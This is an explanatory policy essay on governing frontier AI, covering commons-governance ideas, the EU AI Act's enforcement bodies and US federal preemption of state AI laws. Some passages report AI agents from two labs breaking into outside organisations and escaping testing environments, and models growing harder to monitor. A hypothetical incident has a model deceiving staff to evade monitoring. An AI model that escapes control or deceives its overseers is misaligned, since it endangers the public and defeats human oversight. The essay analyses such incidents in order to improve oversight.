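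Collective choice is much harder for the billions of people affected by AI than for the farmers who share one canal. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked the public for advice, but neither let participants change the rules directly. A medical association can let its members vote on standards for AI, though patients usually have no vote.

In Valencia, monitoring took almost no extra effort because the farmer next in line for water was already there. Doctors who use a diagnostic tool every day will similarly come across some of its mistakes. They are unlikely to discover that the underlying model can also write malware, because that takes deliberate testing and access to the model.

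Graduated sanctions suit small offences that people can repeat. About two-thirds of those fined in Castellón in a given year offended only once. A regulator could likewise start with a small fine for a developer that reports an incident late. But graduated sanctions make little sense for an act that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a very dangerous model.

AI has no equivalent of a weekly water court. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic had to bargain with the department that had restricted it. California's courts gave water users an independent judge, but the Raymond Basin case took seven years and the West Basin case took sixteen. An AI court would have to decide cases within days to be of much use.

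Governments recognise doctors' and lawyers' right to organise by letting these professions license their own members. AI developers have less freedom, because an agreement between rivals to delay their models may count as a cartel under competition law. A government could exempt safety agreements, but it would need to give outsiders a say in them.

Of the Ostroms' ideas, nested authority applies best to AI. A hospital can decide whether to use a tool, a medical body can set standards for such tools, and a national or international authority can decide whether anyone may release the model behind them. This last layer is mostly missing. A state court had authority over Pasadena and all the other groundwater pumpers, but no court has authority over every country that might train a frontier model.

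### Professions, insurers and purchasers

Cosmos Institute, an organisation that runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes, wants existing professions to govern much of the use of AI. It argues that cancer doctors discover an AI tool's errors by using it, so a central regulator cannot know them in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools. An insurer could charge doctors more if they ignored their profession's standards, and a hospital could refuse to buy tools that did not meet them. None of this would require a new law. A developer would have to satisfy many institutions and could not get its way by capturing a single regulator.

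Cosmos Institute presents this as an alternative to activists' proposals to give authority to affected communities. It objects that nobody can say who belongs to such a community, and that an organised minority can take over its meetings. A profession has clearer membership, but it can be captured too. One reader of the essay comments that Elinor Ostrom's farmers wanted both to use their resource and to preserve it, whereas taxi drivers might call a new technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. An association of radiologists could do the same with software that reads scans, and patients might get worse diagnoses.

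Insurers could correct some of this bias, because they pay for doctors' mistakes and would benefit from software that prevents them. But insurers have little reason to worry about harm for which nobody can claim compensation. Purchasers may care mainly about price. The three groups are most likely to correct each other's biases if they have independent evidence about a tool and more than one supplier to choose from.

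Even a careful hospital would have limited power over the model it uses. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Elinor Ostrom distinguishes five rights over a resource: to enter it, to harvest from it, to manage it, to exclude others and to sell these rights. Fishers who held the first three were able to organise themselves. A hospital with an AI subscription has something like the first two, because it can use the model or stop using it but cannot change how the developer trains it or keep anyone else from using it.

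Cosmos Institute concedes that checks on use, however many, would still leave a few companies in control of the most powerful models. It would leave the security of model weights and the limits on dangerous capabilities to states or agreements between them. Professional standards would improve many everyday uses of AI but do little against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank does not need a licence, an insurer or a purchasing officer.

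### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide authority among four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They argue that some systems already make important decisions, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, with little human involvement, while much of the law still expects a human decision-maker who can give reasons. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should count as a legal person.

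They look at five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people believe), authoritative and physical. They adapt the checks and balances of American federalism so that the four actors limit each other. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy.

Cosmos Institute's plan depends on professionals deciding how to use AI, so it has less to offer when a system decides without one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues address that case directly, but their comparison with federalism is imperfect because Texas has its own voters and officials, while an AI model usually belongs to a company that can retrain it or switch it off. Treating the model as a separate actor could obscure the company's power and make it easier for the company to blame the model when something goes wrong.

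Madison also relied on officials having personal motives to resist each other. A developer strongly influences what its model tries to do, so the model would be a poor check on the developer. An AI with its own motives to resist people, companies and governments would be a new danger.

### How many overseers and how many developers?

In a hypothetical example, three overseers test every new model, each catches 70% of dangerous faults, and any one can block a release. If the overseers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

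Now suppose all three rely on the same data from the developer, and 10% of faults do not show up in it. The overseers miss all of those faults and 2.7% of the rest:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.027) ≈ 0.124

The three overseers now miss about 12% of faults. A fourth using the same data would reduce this only to about 11%, and adding more like it could never bring it below 10%. Giving one of the original three its own access to the model would help more. If that overseer also caught 70% of the hidden faults, the three together would miss only about 5% of all faults.

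Giving more overseers a veto also means that more safe models are blocked by mistake. If each of the three overseers independently blocks 5% of safe models, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Patients lose out when a blocked model could have helped doctors treat them.

Adding developers has a different effect. Suppose six developers are each able to release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is:

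1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The risk is 26% even though each developer is fairly careful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger may act even if all the others think that's unwise.

Adding overseers who can stop a dangerous release therefore makes the public safer, while adding developers who can make one increases the risk. If the three overseers with the shared blind spot could block releases from all six developers, the chance of at least one dangerous release would fall from 26% to about 4%, slightly less than the 5% risk from one developer with no overseers. With one developer and the same three overseers, the risk would be about 0.6%, but only if the developer could not use its position to control or dismiss them.

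## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has something like the nested authority that Elinor Ostrom recommended. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, one central office supervises general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, which can do many different tasks. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on these models. Other bodies write standards, certify products and give advice.

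Member states have less freedom than this division suggests. The first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bars them from restricting the development, sale or use of AI unless the Act allows it, because lawmakers wanted one market with one set of rules. Member states keep their general laws on matters such as employment and child protection, even where those laws limit how people use AI. But France could not simply ban the sale of frontier models, whereas American states still pass their own frontier AI laws.

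### Who decides what

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can request technical documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet the rules, oversee most other AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use.

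| Body | What it can decide alone | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Whether to investigate, restrict or fine a general-purpose model's developer | The EU's Court of Justice |
| National market surveillance authorities | Whether to order most other AI systems off their own market | National courts, and the Commission if it or another country objects |
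| Notified bodies | Whether to certify a product that needs outside approval | An appeals procedure; the national authority that approved the body can also suspend it |
| Standards organisations | What a technical standard says | The Commission, which can refuse to recognise the standard |
| AI Board | What advice to give on behalf of member states | The Commission, which can depart from the advice |
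| Advisory forum | What advice to give on behalf of companies and civil society | The Commission, which can depart from the advice |
| Scientific panel | Whether to issue an alert about a model | The Commission, which can decline to act on it |

A national authority's ban on a dangerous AI system can spread to the rest of the EU. If a company does not fix the system in time, the authority can ban it in its own country and notify the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, they must restrict the system too. If somebody does object, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, and the authority must withdraw the ban if it was not.

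The scientific panel is the most unusual of the advisory bodies. It has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They can issue a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission must then inform the AI Board but need not take any further action. The advisory forum has even less power, but it gives campaigners a regular seat. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company.

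### One model, from notification to fine

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act requires only notice, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at a tenth of that threshold. The developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

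Gamma then assesses the risks itself. It has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It also has to reduce any serious dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. No official has to approve the model before its release.

Gamma can show that it is meeting these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells them out in more detail. If Gamma does not sign, it must show in some other way that it complies. Signing does not protect it from investigation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance.

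If the AI Office has doubts, it can ask Gamma for documents and other information. If the answers are inadequate, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can consult the AI Board and evaluate the model itself. According to the rules published on EUR-Lex, the Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of the procedural rules also covered model weights and the computers that host the model.

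Until then, almost everything the AI Office knows about the model comes from Gamma. An evaluation could therefore uncover faults that Gamma's own tests missed, but the office would first need a reason to carry one out.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can then request that Gamma comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with Gamma first. If Gamma offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. However, a recall could not retrieve weights that Gamma had already published.

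Finally, the Commission can fine Gamma up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a big developer, a fine is a smaller threat than withdrawal from the EU market. If Gamma's turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. If a quarter of that revenue came from the EU, Gamma would lose the same amount in about six weeks without access to the EU market.

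The fines are also oddly matched to the dangers. A company can be fined up to 7% of turnover for selling a system for a banned practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A developer that fails to control the risk of its model helping to make a biological weapon can be fined at most 3%.

Gamma can challenge the Commission's decisions at the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This is a much stronger safeguard than Anthropic had in its bargaining over Fable 5, but it can be very slow. The Commission fined Google over its shopping service in 2017, and the litigation lasted until 2024. The Commission also answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

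### A medical scanner built on the same model

If a small company in Porto uses Gamma's model to build software that looks for tumours in scans, Gamma must give the company technical documentation about the model, an item in the list of the Act's annexes (EU-OSHA, 2024). But the Porto company is responsible for the finished product. The software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside approval, so the company must manage its risks, keep records and make sure that doctors can oversee it.

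A notified body then checks the scanner before it goes on sale. The manufacturer pays for the assessment, and notified bodies are often private firms, so they have a commercial reason to be lenient. National authorities can withdraw a body's approval if it does its work badly, which partly counteracts this incentive.

A hospital that buys the scanner must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the software and report serious problems. If the hospital substantially modifies the scanner, it takes over the Porto company's legal duties. These rules give doctors some control over a tool that affects their judgement, though they cannot change the model inside it.

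If the scanner starts missing tumours, the responsible Portuguese authority can order it off the market but cannot order Gamma to retrain the underlying model. If Gamma withholds information the authority needs, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The same fault might affect scanners in ten other countries, so it makes sense for one office to deal with the model. But the people who first notice the fault have to persuade that office to act.

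The division depends partly on whether the same company made both the model and the product. If Gamma sells its own software for screening job applicants, the AI Office supervises it, but if a Lisbon company builds a nearly identical tool on Gamma's model, the Portuguese authority does. Employers that use either tool generally answer to their national authority. An authority that suspects Gamma's own tool of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Supervision stays national for medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts, even if Gamma made both the model and the product.

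Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as the scanner by a year, to 2 August 2028. Existing law on medical devices still applies. The main reasons lawmakers gave were delays in writing technical standards and in appointing national authorities. The standards organisations cannot overrule anybody, but their missed deadlines helped to delay a large part of the law.

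The delay may also last beyond the new dates. A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many of the 27 member states have working authorities. Member states were supposed to designate them by August 2025, and the amendments acknowledge the delay but don't list the countries that were late. Even a full list of authorities would reveal little about whether each had the staff to examine an AI system. According to Uuk, member states shared their experiences of market surveillance at the AI Board's meeting in November 2026, so at least some had started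 work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model developers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during testing. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

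The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored their models after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

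It is not entirely clear how binding the information requests were. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates an AI system, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Act's rules for models are stricter on paper, since they allow a fine for not complying with an information request.

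In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

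Most recently, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks, or in January at the latest. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have authority over these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is stronger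 if the model was already on sale when it escaped, or if the faulty tests were part of the developer's safety work for a model on sale.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest power, taking a model off the European market, would not prevent that model from attacking a hospital in Lyon from a test server in the United States. To stop that, the Commission would need the developer or the US government to cooperate.

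### How much influence civil society had on the code

Independent experts wrote the code of practice as chairs of four working groups. About 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics and campaign groups, were due to discuss the first draft in November 2024, according to a Commission notice republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). The developers that would have to follow the code also had separate workshops with the chairs. Outside groups could comment on each draft but had no vote on the final text, which came out in July 2025.

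Campaigners got some of what they wanted. The final code requires signatories to have outside experts evaluate their most capable models. But a developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The code also names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Human rights groups wanted risks to fundamental rights on that list, but the code leaves developers more discretion over them.

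Developers had leverage that campaigners lacked, because a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Stricter rules might have driven away more companies, which gave the chairs a reason to weaken the code, though this doesn't prove that they did.

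Campaigners have since turned to enforcement. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found. Pressing for this seems a more promising use of their influence than commenting on the code again, since a stricter code would achieve little if nobody could tell whether developers followed it.

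### Too slow or too central?

Critics of the Act complain that it involves too many bodies and also that it gives one body too much power. Both complaints have some truth, and they conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different parts of the system.

The complaint about duplication is strongest for products. Before the 2026 amendments, a machine with an AI safety component faced both the machinery rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules. Lawmakers moved machinery largely out of the Act and let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where another product law protects people equally well. They also created a single application for certifiers that need approval under several laws. In effect, they admitted that the original design had too much overlap. But some overlap is useful, since a medical regulator and an AI regulator may notice different faults in the same scanner.

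For general-purpose models there is much less duplication, because only the Commission can enforce the rules. Even so, it has moved more slowly than the US government, which restricted Fable 5 three days after launch. About four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still assessing answers about incidents that had become public in July. However, it has to give reasons and hear the developer before it imposes a fine, which should make a mistake less likely than with the US government's improvised order.

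The complaint about central power is therefore strongest for models. The Commission decides whether to investigate, judges the evidence and sets the penalty. It is also a political body with other interests to protect. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, according to Soares. A commissioner who feared new tariffs might go easy on an American developer. The Court of Justice would be little help, because courts mainly review what the Commission does rather than the cases it quietly drops.

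Giving all 27 national authorities power over frontier models would be a poor solution. Few could afford the experts, and a developer might face 27 conflicting orders about one model. An EU-wide body also fits better than a national one under the Ostroms' test, which matches an authority's boundaries to the problem. A smaller change would let the scientific panel require an evaluation, with its own access to the model, when it issues an alert. The Commission would still decide on any penalty, but it could no longer avoid a politically awkward case by declining to evaluate the model.

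## State and federal AI law in the United States

American states have much more freedom to regulate frontier developers than EU member states do, because Congress has passed no law on the subject. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither lets the state block a release. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

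Congress could displace all of these laws, a power known as preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Under floor preemption, a federal rule displaces weaker state laws but lets stricter ones stand. For example, many states set a minimum wage above the federal one. Under ceiling preemption, a federal rule displaces even stricter state laws on the same matter. For example, a state cannot require more detailed nutrition labels on packaged food than federal rules do.

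Congress could use ordinary legislation to set either a floor for AI regulation, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. A floor would leave regulation divided among many governments, while a ceiling would give the federal government the final say on whatever it covered. Because Congress could impose a ceiling without amending the Constitution, the states' authority over AI is less secure than that of Dutch school boards, whose funding the Dutch constitution protects.

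### Attempts to override the states without a federal law

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, without setting federal rules to replace state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. The moratorium's opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

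Donald Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

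An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The threat to withhold money could work faster, because a state may give up a law to avoid losing the funds. The Supreme Court limited such threats in the Medicaid case *NFIB v. Sebelius* even when Congress made them, and this one came from the president alone.

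A letter was apparently enough to stop HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state within 15 days, and have a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

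The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House had no power to overrule Utah's legislature, but it had influence over fellow Republicans. Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

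The administration's Justice Department also sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as did Elon Musk's company xAI. The act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and much less with the dangers of frontier models. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025.

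On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that used a different legal theory, describing a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In his December order, Trump had asked the FTC to apply this reasoning to state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful output, on the theory that the altered output would deceive consumers.

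EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would only state the agency's view, which judges could reject. The preemption theory also has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a developer can report an incident without changing its model's answers.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on certain state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the freeze could displace three state laws on frontier developers. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it. The Institute for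 Law & AI thought Congress should reject the draft but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers an excellent first step.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other substantial changes after the original training run. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending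 would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That could become a problem because better training methods keep reducing the computing that a model needs, a concern MIRI also had when drafting its treaty. A developer could eventually match a model that the bill would cover today while staying below the threshold.

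Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to protect laws already in force. The clause sets a ceiling on state requirements and, unlike the June freeze, has no end date.

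The bill's savings clauses exempt several kinds of state law from this bar. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as fraud laws. They could regulate how hospitals, employers and other users deploy AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers regarding training or release. They could also protect minors and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

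The boundaries of these three headings are not entirely clear. Section 9 would stop a state from requiring a safety certificate before release, because certification counts as outside verification, but a law that banned releasing a model likely to cause mass deaths might not fall under any of them. It is also unclear how the section applies to smaller models, because the bill defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or trains a model but defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. A court would have to decide whether a state could demand safety disclosures about, for example, a specialised biology model below the threshold.

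States would keep some enforcement power. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In a June FAQ on the earlier draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's office defended joint enforcement because it avoids making the federal government a single point of failure. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. A lenient federal government could presumably file its own case and settle it for a small sum.

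The commerce secretary would be able to suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the department would have to share its evidence and justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. These orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

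This procedure would have protected Anthropic better than it was protected in the dispute over Fable 5, because the department would have had to give it written reasons and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But courts could not review a preliminary order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary issued a final one. Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks, so a similar order could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

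On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline that would turn the ceiling in section 9(b) into a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

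The outline is not yet a bill, and Trahan had not published its full text by late November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the July version to two committees on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it first, that version expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

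### One incident and three deadlines

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a federal deadline of seven days. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that its model has deceived staff to evade their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. All three laws would require the developer to report the incident.

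| Deadline | No federal law | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 4 March | 4 March | Displaced |
| Federal, 7 days | None | 8 March | 8 March |
| California, 15 days | 16 March | Displaced | Displaced |

Under the floor, New York officials would still hear about the incident on 4 March, four days before the deadline for telling the federal government. Under the ceiling, nobody would be entitled to a report until 8 March. In both cases, California's deadline would disappear, and California would depend on the federal government to pass on the report. Residents of the many states with no such law would gain the same seven-day rule either way.

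The FRONTIER Act's deadline is 72 hours, the same as New York's. If federal law set that as a ceiling, New York would lose its own reporting system, but the deadline there would not change. California's general deadline is longer, so the federal one would override it even if federal law set only a floor.

### When is a state law "more protective"?

A state law can be stricter than a federal one in some respects and weaker in others. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Compared with the seven-day federal rule, it would be weaker for ordinary incidents and stricter for urgent ones. A court comparing one provision at a time could keep the 24-hour rule and discard the 15-day rule, but it would have no obvious answer if it had to judge the law as a whole.

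The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would cover any theft of a frontier model's weights. A state could require reports within a day but use California's definition. If thieves then stole the weights of ten frontier models in a year and one theft led to an injury, the state would receive one report within a day, while federal officials would receive a report of each theft within three days. Which law protects people better depends on whether it matters more to learn of the harmful theft sooner or to learn of the other nine at all.

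Comparing laws is even harder when they impose different duties. Utah's HB 286 would have let whistleblowers sue, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving them no channel for reporting violations. A state with strong whistleblower rights and no audits might or might not uncover more wrongdoing than one with annual audits, and there is no common unit for comparing the two approaches.

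California's law and the federal bill also cover different companies. California counts a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill sets a much lower revenue threshold but also requires high spending on AI. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending would therefore be large in California but not under the federal bill. Only the federal bill would count a new company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending as large.

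If Congress leaves the comparison to the courts, developers may not know for years which laws bind them. If the Commerce Department makes the comparison instead, an administration that dislikes state regulation could declare most state laws weaker. Congress could avoid much of the problem by displacing a state law only where a developer cannot obey both it and federal law. California could then keep its 15-day rule, and a developer could satisfy it by sending the state a copy of its earlier report to the federal government.

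### Why states, and why Washington?

At a debate on 1 December, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia defended state laws, calling states "laboratories of democracy" that could try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He also criticised the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A permanent ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reports would be narrower than the June freeze but even harder to adapt.

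Fiefia nevertheless wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides authority in a fairly similar way, although its section 9(b) would bar much of his own HB 286. He argues that states acted because Congress had not. A state law can be a sensible stopgap even if a federal one would be better.

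The White House wants to bar states from regulating AI development at all. Its March framework describes development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The interstate effects are hard to dispute, since a model trained in Texas can be used to help attack a hospital in Ohio. This supports having a federal rule, but a minimum standard that states could exceed would address such an attack just as well as a rule that barred stricter state laws.

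A better argument for a ceiling is that one state can end up regulating the others. A developer with a single security team may follow California's rules everywhere, though people in Utah cannot vote for California's legislature. That may be welcome when California requires only a safety plan, but it would be harder to accept if its rules delayed a medical model that patients in other states wanted.

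Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argues for one national standard on grounds of cost. In a debate, he complained that some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He expects small businesses to suffer most and some services to leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, makes a similar case for preventing a patchwork of state rules.

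Butler agrees that a federal law could make the rules more consistent, but he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. States would then have little reason to go further, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts as they do now. But a compromise that can get past the president may well copy weaker state rules. Unless the law let states exceed the federal standard, the stricter states would then have weaker protections than before it passed.

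### Evidence on learning and cost

States copy each other's AI laws. HB 286 used the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents closely follows the one in SB 53. This copying does not show that anyone checked whether the original law worked. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there seems to be no study of whether it has made frontier AI safer.

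Other fields offer better evidence. In a 2006 study of children's health insurance, the political scientist Craig Volden found that states were more likely to copy those that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Laws on data breaches are a closer comparison. California passed the first one in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Most states had already adopted them by then, without waiting for proof that they worked.

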